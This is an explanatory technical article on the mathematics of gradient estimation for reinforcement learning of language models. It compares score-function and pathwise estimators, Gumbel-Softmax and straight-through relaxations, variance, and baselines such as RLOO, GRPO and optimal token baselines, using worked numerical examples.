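The right-hand side is the pathwise average. The step also produces terms at plus and minus infinity, which vanish if the density shrinks faster than the reward grows. In a network, the centre of the noise depends on the parameters, and its derivative multiplies both sides. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a differentiable reward and credits it to a 2012 paper by Fairbank and Alonso.

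The same calculation accounts for the step reward. If R jumps at some point, integration by parts has to stop there and start again on the other side, which leaves an extra term:

E[R(y) · score function] = E[R′(y)] + (size of the jump) · (density of y at the jump)

For the robot this is 0 + 1 × 0.242. The pathwise estimator computes only the part with R′, so if a reward has both slopes and jumps, the estimator leaves out the jumps' contribution to the gradient. Mohamed and colleagues describe extensions that smooth the function across the jumps, or treat the smooth and non-smooth regions separately, but these require knowing something about where the jumps are.

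L'Ecuyer's 1990 paper *A Unified View of the IPA, SF, and LR Gradient Estimation Techniques* presents the pathwise method as a degenerate special case of the likelihood-ratio method. Which method results depends on what one counts as the random outcome. When the reward contains the parameters θ, Glynn's formula for the gradient has one term with the score function and another with the direct derivative of the reward. If the landing point y is the random outcome, its distribution depends on θ and the gradient comes from the score-function term. If the error ε is the random outcome, its distribution does not depend on θ, so the score function is zero and the whole gradient comes from the direct derivative. Treating some of the randomness one way and the rest the other way gives mixtures of the two methods.

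*A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients* (2019) derives both gradients by treating probability as a fluid that flows when the parameters change. The likelihood ratio gradient measures how the density changes at a fixed output, while the reparameterization gradient follows a bit of the fluid and measures how its reward changes. The divergence theorem, which serves as integration by parts in several dimensions, converts between the two.

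### Why a differentiable reward model is not enough for text

A reward model supplies the slope R′, but plain backpropagation from the predicted rating also needs a differentiable route from the parameters to the text. Sampling a token can be written in the form y = g(θ, ε) using the Gumbel-Max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, the trick draws a separate number u between 0 and 1, converts it into noise, −log(−log u), and adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the largest total. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) starts from this trick to build its relaxation. Each token is picked with exactly the probability the policy assigns it, and the noise does not depend on the parameters. But picking the largest total is a step function. With the noise fixed, a slight change in the parameters nearly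 always leaves the choice of token unchanged, and occasionally switches it to another token.

In the two-answer policy with ratings of 7 for A and 3 for B, the policy outputs A when θ plus the difference between the two noise values is above zero. This is the same problem as the robot's throw at the line, but with a differently shaped noise distribution. The reward jumps by 4 when the sum crosses zero, and at p(A) = 0.2 the noise difference has a density of 0.16 at that point. The true gradient is the product of these two numbers, 0.64. Backpropagation through the choice gives 0, whether the ratings come from a person or a reward model.

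One can differentiate the reward model with respect to its input. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the derivative gives how slightly changing those numbers affects the reward. But the changed embedding generally matches no token, so the policy cannot output it. The same problem arises for game-playing agents. *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) studies an algorithm for training several agents together, in which a differentiable network called a critic predicts the reward that will follow an action. The critic's slope is useful when the action is the torque on a motor, which can be adjusted slightly, but an agent that can only go up or down has no slightly different action to take.

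Asadulaev and colleagues locate where the gradient path breaks in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. The network's internal state produces probabilities, the probabilities produce a sampled token, and the token's embedding feeds into the next state. Backpropagation cannot pass through the sampled token, but it can still reach earlier positions through the attention mechanism, which connects each position directly to the internal states at earlier ones. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that the missing route matters little when the policy is nearly certain of its next token, and they bound what is lost by a quantity that grows with the policy's uncertainty. The bound assumes a smoothed version of sampling, because the real step has no useful derivative to compare with. Their experiments also use a simple label-copying task with a reward chosen to be differentiable, a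 set-up they call "partially toy-like". The missing route does not bias an ordinary policy gradient, which never needs a derivative through the token.

### Gumbel-Softmax

A relaxation replaces the discrete choice with a smooth stand-in. Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang and colleagues and another group introduced independently in 2016, keeps the noise from the Gumbel-Max trick but does not pick a winner. It gives every token a weight:

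w_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they spread. The trainer then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the noise and compute the weights.
2. Average the token embeddings using these weights, which gives a blend of tokens.
3. Feed the blend to the reward model and read off its rating.
4. Backpropagate from the rating through the blend and the weights to the policy's parameters.

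In the two-answer example, suppose the noise is 1.2 for A and 0.1 for B. The totals are −0.41 and −0.12, so the Gumbel-Max trick picks B. At τ = 1 the blend is 43% A and 57% B. At τ = 0.1 it is 5% A and 95% B, which is close to choosing B outright.

The gradient is now exact for the wrong objective, the average rating of blends instead of the average rating of answers. The difference between these averages depends on the temperature. The figures below assume that the reward model rates blends in proportion to their mix, so a half-and-half blend gets a 5.

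| Temperature τ | Weight on A in this draw | Average gradient | Largest possible single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The true gradient is 0.64. At a high temperature, every blend is close to half and half whatever the policy's probabilities, so the estimated gradient is close to zero. At a low temperature, the bias is negligible, but about 80% of the estimates are below 0.1 and a few large ones account for most of the average. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the smooth curve turns back into the step. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping at a small value above zero.

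A reward model won't necessarily score a blend of words in proportion to the mix. It was trained on people's ratings of whole answers in ordinary text, so its training doesn't determine its score for an input that is 43% one word and 57% another. This problem can compound in long texts, because the policy has to take its own blended tokens as input to produce the next one.

### The straight-through estimator

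With the straight-through estimator, the policy samples a real token on the forward pass, and the reward model rates that token instead of a blend. Sampling has no derivative, so the software substitutes one on the backward pass. The original version, by Bengio and colleagues in 2013, computes the substitute as if the sample were equal to its average. For the two-answer policy, let z be 1 for A and 0 for B. The average of z is p, so the substitute for dz/dθ is dp/dθ, which is 0.16 in the example. The gradient estimate is 0.16 times the slope of the reward model at the sampled answer.

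The slope of the reward at one answer may be a poor guide to the difference in reward between two answers. The three reward models below all give A a 7 and B a 3, so the true gradient is 0.64 in each case.

| Reward model | Rating of a half-and-half blend | Slope at B | Slope at A | Average straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4z | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 3 + 4z² | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.26 |
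| 3 − 6z + 10z² | 2.5 | −6 | 14 | −0.32 |

Training with the last reward model would move the policy away from the better answer. More samples would not fix the problem, and the ratings of the actual answers would not reveal it. The score-function estimator gives 0.64 on average for all three reward models, because it uses only the values 7 and 3.

Jang and colleagues combine the two relaxations by choosing a real token on the forward pass and using the Gumbel-Softmax derivative on the backward pass. Tilbury and colleagues explain that this confines the bias to the backward pass, the only one that needs a derivative. The temperature still matters because it shapes the substituted derivative.

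A biased estimate can train a better network than an unbiased but noisy one. Jang and colleagues trained networks with discrete internal choices to fill in the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way choices, the test loss (lower is better) was 73.1 for the score-function estimator, 61.8 for straight-through, 59.0 for Gumbel-Softmax and 59.7 for the combined version. But when networks with two-way choices learned to generate whole digits, straight-through did worse than the score-function estimator, with a loss of 116.0 against 112.2, and Gumbel-Softmax did better than both, at 105.0.

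Tilbury and colleagues investigated whether bias from the combined version was hurting their multi-agent algorithm's performance on grid-world tasks, where agents move between squares. They compared four alternatives on nine tasks. The best one replaced the random noise in the backward pass with fixed adjustments and raised total reward by up to 55%. Its designers intended it to reduce variance, so the improvement does not show that bias had caused the poorer performance.

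In all of these experiments, the loss or the critic was differentiable. A trainer with only human ratings or unit-test results would have to fit a differentiable model to them before using either relaxation, and the gradient would then depend on that model's slopes at inputs nobody had rated.

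## Why the score-function estimate is noisier

Score-function estimates are correct on average, but a trainer has only a limited number of samples for each update. The usefulness of an update therefore also depends on how widely single estimates scatter. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For one sample and one parameter, Mohamed and colleagues write it as

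Var = E[(R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y))²] − (∇J(θ))²

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, has the same units as the gradient. Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N, so halving the typical error (the standard error) takes four times as many samples.

In the two-answer example with ratings of 7 and 3, the estimate is 5.6 one time in five and −0.6 otherwise. The average of the squares is 6.56, and subtracting the square of the gradient, 0.64², leaves a variance of 6.15. The standard deviation is 2.48, nearly four times the gradient. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 1,500 samples. If p(A) were 0.01 instead of 0.2, it would take about 31,000, because the better answer would rarely appear.

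Gradient ascent can tolerate a lot of noise, since many small steps average it out. Lower variance still helps, because it allows larger steps and may reduce the number needed.

### A reward with a constant slope

For a simple comparison, suppose the robot's throws land at y = θ + σε, where σ is their standard deviation, and the reward is the distance past the line, R(y) = y. Aiming one unit further adds one unit to the expected reward, so the true gradient is 1.

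The pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward, which is exactly 1 for every throw, so the variance is zero.

The score function is ε/σ, and multiplying it by the reward gives

(θ + σε) · ε/σ = (θ/σ) · ε + ε²

The first term averages 0 and the second averages 1, so the estimator is unbiased. The variance of ε is 1, that of ε² is 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the estimate is therefore

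θ²/σ² + 2

With θ = 10 and σ = 1, the variance of the score-function estimate is 102. A throw that lands one unit too far gives an estimate of 11, and a throw that lands one unit short gives −9. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 102/0.1² = 10,200 throws, while the pathwise estimator needs one.

Almost all of this variance comes from the reward of about 10 that every throw earns. Multiplying that common 10 by a random error adds noise without helping to compare one throw with another. Subtracting 10 from every reward would reduce the variance to 2.

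More accurate throws make the estimate noisier. With σ = 0.1 the variance is 10,002, because the landing points hardly differ and the estimator divides by σ to recover the slope from these small differences. With σ = 10 the variance is only 3. Wilder throws don't change the average reward here because the reward is a straight line, but for most rewards they would change the expected reward the trainer is trying to raise.

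### One reward for many random choices

Now suppose the robot throws d balls in each round, with a separate aim for each, and receives only the total distance. To set aside the effect of the reward's general level, measure the total from its mean, which makes the reward σ(ε₁ + … + ε_d). The estimate for the first aim is

ε₁ · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_d) = ε₁² + ε₁ε₂ + … + ε₁ε_d

The term ε₁² averages 1, which is the correct gradient, and has a variance of 2. Each of the other d − 1 terms averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The d terms are uncorrelated, so the total variance is d + 1. With 1,000 balls, the variance is 1,001, and reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 rounds. The pathwise estimate is still exactly 1 for every aim.

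The extra terms arise because the trainer has to credit one number to every random choice. If the first ball lands slightly too far in a round where the others do well, the update raises the first aim by much more than that ball's result justifies. In another round, the first ball makes the same error while the others do badly, and the update lowers the aim. These effects cancel only over many rounds. Backpropagation through the reward avoids the extra terms by tracing how each aim affects the total, so the other balls drop out of the calculation. Mohamed and colleagues call this "automatic provenance tracking".

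The variance grows faster if the mean reward isn't subtracted. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that adds up D random coordinates, each with an average of 1/2. The variance of the score-function estimate grows with the square of D, because the average reward is D/2 and its square enters the variance. In another of their examples, every output gets a reward of 100. The true gradient is zero, but with σ = 1 the robot's estimates for a single aim would be 100ε, with a variance of 10,000.

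### Longer sequences

A game or a written answer also involves many random choices in sequence. Glynn analysed this case in 1987 for simulations that run for n steps and record an average cost. The estimate multiplies the average cost by the sum of n score functions. As the run gets longer, the average cost settles to a constant, but the variance of the sum grows in proportion to n. The variance of the gradient estimate therefore grows linearly with the length of the run. Glynn credits this observation to Reiman and Weiss, who made it the year before.

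For example, suppose a policy chooses between A and B with equal probability at every step and earns 1 for the whole run whatever it chooses. Each step's score function is 0.5 or −0.5, with a variance of 0.25, so the gradient estimate from one run has a variance of 2.5 for 10 steps and 250 for 1,000 steps. Keeping the same standard error for the longer runs takes 100 times as many of them, and each is 100 times as long, so the total number of steps rises by a factor of 10,000. This linear growth in variance is still mild compared with the exponential growth that reusing samples from an older policy can cause.

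Nakayama reports in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators* that Reiman and Weiss repeated the argument in their *Sensitivity Analysis for Simulations via Likelihood Ratios* (1989) and tested the method on a queue with moderate traffic. Relative to the quantities being estimated, the standard deviations of their derivative estimates were several times larger than that of their estimate of the queue's performance. Nakayama also proves that derivatives are not always harder to estimate. In a machine whose components rarely fail, simulation can estimate how some components' failure rates affect the chance of a breakdown about as accurately as it can estimate the chance itself. As failures become rarer, both estimates get worse at the same rate.

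Language models show a similar pattern. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the model Qwen2.5-7B to generate 128 answers to one randomly chosen mathematics question, and computed a gradient for each answer. For the attention weights in the model's last layer, each gradient's squared distance from the average of all 128 rose roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

Their explanation treats every token as adding the same variance and ignores correlations between the tokens' contributions. This is an approximation, because one reward multiplies all the score functions in an answer and can make their contributions correlated. The model also determined the length of each answer, so long answers may have differed from short ones in other ways. The result still matches Glynn's analysis, and He and colleagues use it to justify giving long answers less weight in each update.

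Suh and colleagues combine the effects of dimension and length in one bound. A policy runs for T steps and adds n random numbers with standard deviation σ to its action at each step. If the total reward never exceeds B_R in size, and B_π limits how strongly the actions respond to the parameters, then the variance of an average over N runs is at most

(B_R² · B_π² / N) · Tn/σ²

The bound depends on the number of random draws, but not separately on the number of parameters. A large network that makes few random draws can therefore have a less noisy gradient estimate than a small network that makes many.

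### Steep and rapidly changing rewards

The bound also contains no derivative of the reward, so it doesn't depend on how steep the reward is. The pathwise variance does depend on the slope, which can be very steep even when the reward's values are small.

When R(y) = sin(ky), with k = 100 and σ = 1, the reward stays between −1 and 1 but completes about 16 waves per unit of distance. Its slope, 100 cos(100y), swings between −100 and 100, so the pathwise variance is close to 100²/2 = 5,000. The score-function estimate, ε sin(100y), is never larger in size than ε, so its variance cannot exceed 1 and is about 0.5 here. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 50 throws with the score-function estimator and 500,000 with the pathwise estimator.

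Neither estimator would help the robot improve here. Its throws scatter over so many waves that moving the aim barely changes the expected reward, which means the true gradient is practically zero. The score-function estimator just needs fewer throws to get close to that value.

A reward's Lipschitz constant, L, is the steepest rate at which the reward can change. For the robot's aim, each pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward, which lies between −L and L, so the variance cannot exceed L². In the sine example this limit is 10,000, twice the actual variance. Mohamed and colleagues cite proofs that a bound based on L² also holds for bell-curve noise in many dimensions, with no extra factor for the number of dimensions. Adding random choices therefore does not by itself make pathwise estimates noisier, although it can raise L by making the reward steeper.

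Steepness alone does not cause noise either. If the robot earned 100 points per unit of distance, every pathwise estimate would be exactly 100. Variance appears when the slope differs from one throw to the next. For bell-curve noise, it is at most

σ² · E[R″(y)²]

where R″ is the rate at which the slope changes. A straight-line reward has R″ = 0 and no variance. For the earlier target task, with R(y) = −(y − 3)² and σ = 1, R″ is −2 everywhere and the bound is 4, which is exactly the pathwise variance. The Lipschitz bound does not apply to this task, because the reward gets steeper without limit as the ball lands further from the target.

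### Comparing three kinds of reward

Xu, Quiroz and colleagues (2018), in *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick*, showed that pathwise estimates have lower variance than score-function estimates for quadratic functions like the target reward, assuming bell-curve noise that is independent in each dimension. They were studying variational inference, which fits a simple probability distribution to a complicated one. They describe their assumptions as idealised, and the result does not carry over to every smooth reward.

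Mohamed and colleagues compared the estimators on three families of functions, (y − k)², exp(−ky²) and cos(ky), where k controls the function's shape and y comes from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. They calculated the variances by numerical integration and plotted them against k. The values below come from applying the variance formula to the gradient with respect to the mean, at the values of k where they also plotted the functions.

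| Function | k | Score-function variance | Pathwise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (y − k)² | −3 | 495 | 4 |
| (y − k)² | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| (y − k)² | 3 | 87 | 4 |
| exp(−ky²) | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.016 |
| exp(−ky²) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| exp(−ky²) | 10 | 0.077 | 0.94 |
| cos(ky) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.039 |
| cos(ky) | 1.58 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| cos(ky) | 5 | 0.50 | 12.5 |

The quadratic with k = 3 is equivalent to the robot's target task at an aim of 1, because reversing the sign of a reward doesn't change the variance. For the quadratics, the score-function estimator is always noisier than the pathwise estimator, by a factor of about 7 to 124. Moving the target further away increases only the score-function variance.

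For the other two families, the pathwise estimate becomes the noisier one as k rises. At k = 10 the exponential is a narrow peak around zero. Most samples land where the function is nearly flat, and a few land on the sides of the peak, where the slope reaches 2.7, so the pathwise estimates vary a lot. The score-function estimates stay small because the function is close to zero for most samples. This advantage matters in practice because the true gradient, about −0.13, is large enough to be worth estimating. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient's magnitude takes about 460 samples with the score-function estimator and 5,700 with the pathwise estimator.

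In machine learning, the function being averaged is often a network that changes during training. Mohamed and colleagues warn that an estimator's variance can therefore change too, as it does when k varies along one of their curves. The right choice of estimator may then change during training. Steep slopes also occur in simulations of stiff contacts and chaotic motion.

Mohamed and colleagues describe a third method, the measure-valued derivative, which uses only reward values but compares them in pairs. For the robot, the trainer draws a random distance w, finds the rewards for landing w beyond the aim and w short of it, and multiplies their difference by a constant. With the reward R(y) = y and σ = 1, the variance of this estimate is about 0.27 at any aim, compared with 102 for the score-function estimate at θ = 10.

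The paired method needs two evaluations of the reward for each parameter of the distribution. A robot with 1,000 aims would need 2,000 evaluations for one gradient estimate. A score-function estimate for all 1,000 aims needs only one evaluation. With the reward measured from its mean, that estimate has a variance of 1,001, and averaging 2,000 such estimates reduces the variance to about 0.5. The paired method would still have a variance of 0.27, provided the other 999 balls landed in the same places in both halves of each pair. Its advantage therefore shrinks to a factor of about two when both methods use the same number of evaluations.

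## Baselines: how subtracting a reference value reduces the noise

For the robot that aims 10 units past the line, subtracting 10 from every reward cuts the variance from 102 to 2. The 10 is a baseline, b, and the difference R(y) − b is the advantage. With a baseline, the estimator becomes

∇J(θ) = E[(R(y) − b) · ∇log π_θ(y)]

### Why the average stays the same

Subtracting b removes b · E[∇log π_θ(y)] from the average, and this term is zero:

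E[∇log π_θ(y)] = Σ π_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y)/π_θ(y) = Σ ∇π_θ(y) = ∇Σ π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always add up to 1, so any change in θ that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. Subtracting b therefore adds no bias, whatever its value. This was easy to miss, as Weaver and Tao (2013) point out in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2001. In 1998 Marbach and Tsitsiklis had warned that any baseline other than the average reward causes a bias proportional to its distance from that average. They had not noticed that the constant of proportionality is zero, because it is a sum of terms like the one above.

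The proof takes b outside the average, which is allowed only if b does not depend on the output being scored. Suppose a trainer subtracts a separate prediction for each answer, 7 for A and 3 for B. Every advantage is then zero and the policy learns nothing. If the prediction for A is 8 instead, a sample of A contributes −0.8 and a sample of B contributes 0, so the average is −0.16 and training favours the worse answer. Williams's definition of REINFORCE requires the baseline to be independent of the output, given the network's weights and input. The baseline may still depend on the prompt, earlier rewards, tokens before the one being scored, or other answers that the policy drew separately.

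### Three baselines for the same two answers

In the example with ratings of 7 and 3 and p(A) = 0.2, the mean rating is 3.8. The table compares using this mean as the baseline with using no baseline and with using b = 6.2.

| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average | Variance | Samples for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | −0.6 | 0.64 | 6.15 | about 1,500 |
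| 3.8 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 225 |
| 6.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |

Both 3.8 and 6.2 lie between the two ratings, so a sample of B now raises θ, just as a sample of A does.

The variance in the last row is zero because this example has only two answers and one parameter. With more answers, some variance generally remains. To find 6.2, the trainer would need both ratings and the probability of A, which are enough to compute the gradient without sampling.

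### Deriving the best constant baseline

Write S² for the squared length of the score function, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. Since b does not change the average estimate, minimising the variance means minimising the average squared estimate:

E[(R − b)² · S²] = E[R² · S²] − 2b · E[R · S²] + b² · E[S²]

This is a parabola in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

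b* = E[R · S²] / E[S²]

The best baseline is therefore a weighted average of the rewards, in which outputs with large score functions count for more. In the example, S² is 0.64 for A and 0.04 for B. A is sampled a quarter as often as B but has 16 times the weight per sample, so A's rating gets 80% of the total weight and the baseline is 6.2: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3. Dayan showed in 1990 that, with two outputs, the best baseline multiplies each output's rating by the probability of the other output and adds the results.

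Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat baselines as control variates, a standard way to make estimates from random samples less noisy. The idea is to subtract a quantity that has a known average and rises and falls with the estimate. Here that quantity is b times the score function, whose average is zero. They prove that a constant baseline b adds this much variance to the minimum:

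E[S²] · (b − b*)²

In the example, E[S²] is 0.16, so using the mean rating of 3.8 as the baseline instead of the optimal 6.2 adds 0.16 × (3.8 − 6.2)² = 0.92 to the variance. Any baseline between 0 and 12.4 gives a lower variance than no baseline, but a baseline of 20 would raise the variance to about 30.

The mean is a good choice when the reward and S² are nearly independent, but otherwise it can increase the variance. Suppose A passes a test and earns 1, B fails and earns 0, and the policy already picks A 90% of the time. The best baseline is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Using no baseline is equivalent to using 0, which is off by 0.1 and gives a variance of 0.0009. The mean reward, 0.9, is off by 0.8 and gives a variance of 0.0576, 64 times as much. Reaching a standard error of 10% of the gradient then takes about 710 samples instead of 11. With the mean as baseline, each common success contributes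 0.01 to the estimate and each rare failure 0.81, so the estimate depends on how many failures are sampled. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the exact mean gives a higher variance than using no baseline whenever the policy succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

### Running averages and reward-to-go

A trainer rarely knows the mean reward in advance. Williams's solution is a running average of past rewards,

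b_t = α · r_{t−1} + (1 − α) · b_{t−1}

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. If α is 0.1, the last baseline was 4 and the last reward was 7, the new baseline is 4.3. The current reward enters the average only after the update, so the baseline stays independent of the current output. For language models, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe a plain average of all rewards so far as a strong choice that needs no extra parameters.

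Using one average for all prompts still leaves avoidable noise. If answers to an easy question earn about 9 and answers to a hard one about 2, a shared baseline of 5.5 gives both good and bad answers to the easy question an advantage of about 3.5. Williams therefore also allows the baseline to depend on the input.

When rewards arrive during a task, there is another source of noise to remove. An action cannot affect rewards that the policy earned before taking it. Let s_t be the score function of the action at step t, and r_k the reward at an earlier step k. By the time the policy chooses its action, r_k is a fixed number, so s_t · r_k averages to zero for the same reason that b times the score function does. Dropping all such terms gives

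∇J(θ) = E[Σ s_t · G_t], where G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

G_t, the reward-to-go, is the total reward from step t onward. If three steps earn 2, 0 and 5, the actions get credit for 7, 5 and 5 instead of 7 each. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that if every step's reward is equally noisy, using the reward-to-go roughly halves the reward noise over the whole sequence. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as with a rated reply, because every token's reward-to-go is then the full rating.

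Trainers can cut the noise further by discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γ^k, with γ below 1. This shrinks distant rewards, but it biases the gradient because some of them depend on the action. Weaver and Tao report that in tasks that continue indefinitely, the best constant baseline approaches the long-term average reward as γ approaches 1 and the bias disappears. With little discounting, each score function multiplies the sum of many later rewards. Most of these are too distant for the action to influence, and the average reward predicts them well. Weaver and Tao prove the baseline result for one action's contribution to the estimate and leave the full proof to a longer version of the paper.

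Weaver and Tao also tested the theorem on a three-state system, making 300 gradient estimates for each combination of baseline and discount. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average at γ = 0.99. The theorem applies to long-running tasks, so it doesn't conflict with the pass-or-fail example, where the policy makes one choice and gets one reward. A language model that gets a single reward for a whole answer is closer to the pass-or-fail example.

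### Learned value functions

In a long task, a good baseline depends on the current state. The value function V(s) is the average reward-to-go from state s if the policy continues as usual. Subtracting it gives the advantage

A_t = G_t − V(s_t)

Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the policy wins 60% of the time from its current position. Its next move gets an advantage of 0.4 if it wins the game and −0.6 if it loses. Nobody knows V exactly, so trainers fit a separate network to it, usually by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the observed G_t. In actor-critic methods, this network is the critic and the policy is the actor. A poor critic used only as a baseline adds variance but no bias, because V(s_t) depends only on what happened before the action.

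Many actor-critic methods also use the critic in place of the later rewards:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the move lowers the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, its advantage is −0.2 immediately, and luck later in the game has no effect on it. But V(s_{t+1}) depends on the action, so the baseline proof doesn't cover it. If the critic wrongly values the new position at 0.7, the bad move gets +0.1, and more samples won't correct the error. PPO normally uses a compromise called generalised advantage estimation. Without discounting, it is

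A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

When λ = 0, the estimate is δ_t alone. When λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving G_t − V(s_t), which has no bias but the most variance.

An inaccurate critic can sometimes give a less noisy gradient estimate than an exact one. Greensmith and colleagues give the example of a task in which every state has the same value, c, so no action matters and the true gradient is zero. Weighting each score function by the correct value of the next state, c, produces random estimates that average zero, while a critic that wrongly outputs 0 everywhere gives exactly zero every time. Subtracting V(s_t) from the correct value would also remove the noise in this case, since c − c = 0. More generally, Greensmith and colleagues recommend training a baseline to minimise the variance of the gradient estimate rather than its own prediction error, and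 they report improvements in preliminary simulations.

### Several answers to the same prompt

For a language model, the critic is often as large as the policy, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes its training as notoriously unstable. A simpler alternative is to draw k answers to the same prompt and use their rewards as baselines for one another. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to Kool and colleagues (2019), compares each answer with the mean of the others:

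A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The policy draws the other answers independently, so this baseline introduces no bias. GRPO starts from the mean of the whole group:

A_i = R_i − (1/k) · Σ_j R_j

GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which includes the reward of the answer being scored. This breaks the independence condition and shrinks the average gradient. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 7, 3, 3 and 3. RLOO, which leaves out the answer's own reward, gives the first an advantage of 4 and the others −1.33 each, while GRPO gives 3 and −1 before any further scaling. In every group of k answers, each GRPO advantage is exactly 1 − 1/k times the RLOO advantage, so a larger step size would compensate completely.

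The mean of a small group is itself noisy. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the resulting error. In the 7-and-3 example, the formula gives the following variances for one gradient estimate from k answers.

| Answers | No baseline | Exact mean, 3.8 | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.08 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.058 | 0.061 |

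By 16 answers, RLOO is almost as good as knowing the mean. But a trainer who can afford only a fixed number of answers per update has to take larger groups from fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues derive the group size that minimises the total error:

k* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, and c₃ measures the noise from estimating the baseline within a group. If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is 8. In experiments, the best size differed between datasets and changed during training. Estimating it repeatedly gave more accurate gradients and better-trained models than using a fixed group size, with modest extra computation.

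### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the ratings agree. The division makes the advantages independent of the rating scale, so scoring out of 100 instead of 10 changes nothing. It also removes information about how much the answers differ. Ratings of 7, 3, 3 and 3 give advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58, and so do ratings of 7.1, 7, 7 and 7. If the difference of 0.1 is only a rater's inconsistency, GRPO responds to it as strongly as to a difference of 4.

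With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the advantages grow about fourfold. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, relative to prompts it solves about half the time.

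*BNPO* (2025), a paper on another way of normalising rewards, claims that dividing can further reduce the variance when rewards vary widely. Dividing every estimate by the same number would shrink the gradient and its noise equally, so it would be no more useful than a smaller step size. Division can help only by giving less weight to prompts with widely spread rewards, and then the update no longer follows the gradient of the original expected reward.

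### Optimal baselines for language models

The optimal baseline depends on the size of each answer's score function, and computing this exactly for a large model takes a separate backward pass for each answer. In 2025, Hao and colleagues avoided this computation with a method called OPO, which uses an answer's length as a stand-in for that size. Li and colleagues dispute that length is a good stand-in. They estimated the total squared size of the token score functions in each answer and found that it varied widely among answers of the same length. Within a group, longer answers tended to have smaller totals. This seems to conflict with the finding by He and colleagues that gradient noise grew in proportion to length. However, He and colleagues measured gradients in one layer for one question, while Li and colleagues used an approximation based on the token probabilities.

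Their own method gives each token position t its own baseline:

B_t = E[G_t · W_t] / E[W_t]

W_t adds up the squared sizes of the score functions of the tokens up to t. To avoid extra backward passes, they approximate each token's term by

1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)²

where π(y_t) is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds almost nothing, while a choice between two equally likely tokens adds 0.5. The baseline therefore depends most on the rewards of answers that contained many uncertain choices.

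Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on mathematics problems with groups of 16 answers. The best score each method reached on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was 25.3% for GRPO, 24.4% for RLOO, 27.3% for OPO, 30.1% for the optimal baseline for whole answers and 30.3% for the token version. On AMC23, another contest set, the token version scored 85.1% and the whole-answer version 80.6%. The token version also did about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32, and the smaller groups required about two-thirds fewer generated tokens.

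These results suggest better baselines can matter in practice, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. RLOO scored six points below GRPO on AMC23, although the effects of their baselines differ only by a constant factor, so chance or GRPO's division by the standard deviation may account for gaps of this size. The baseline is also "optimal" only for a simplified objective that ignores some interactions between tokens. The method estimates B_t from a group that includes the answer being scored. Li and colleagues consider the resulting bias negligible, but unlike the bias from GRPO's mean, it may not shrink the gradient uniformly, because the weights differ between answers.

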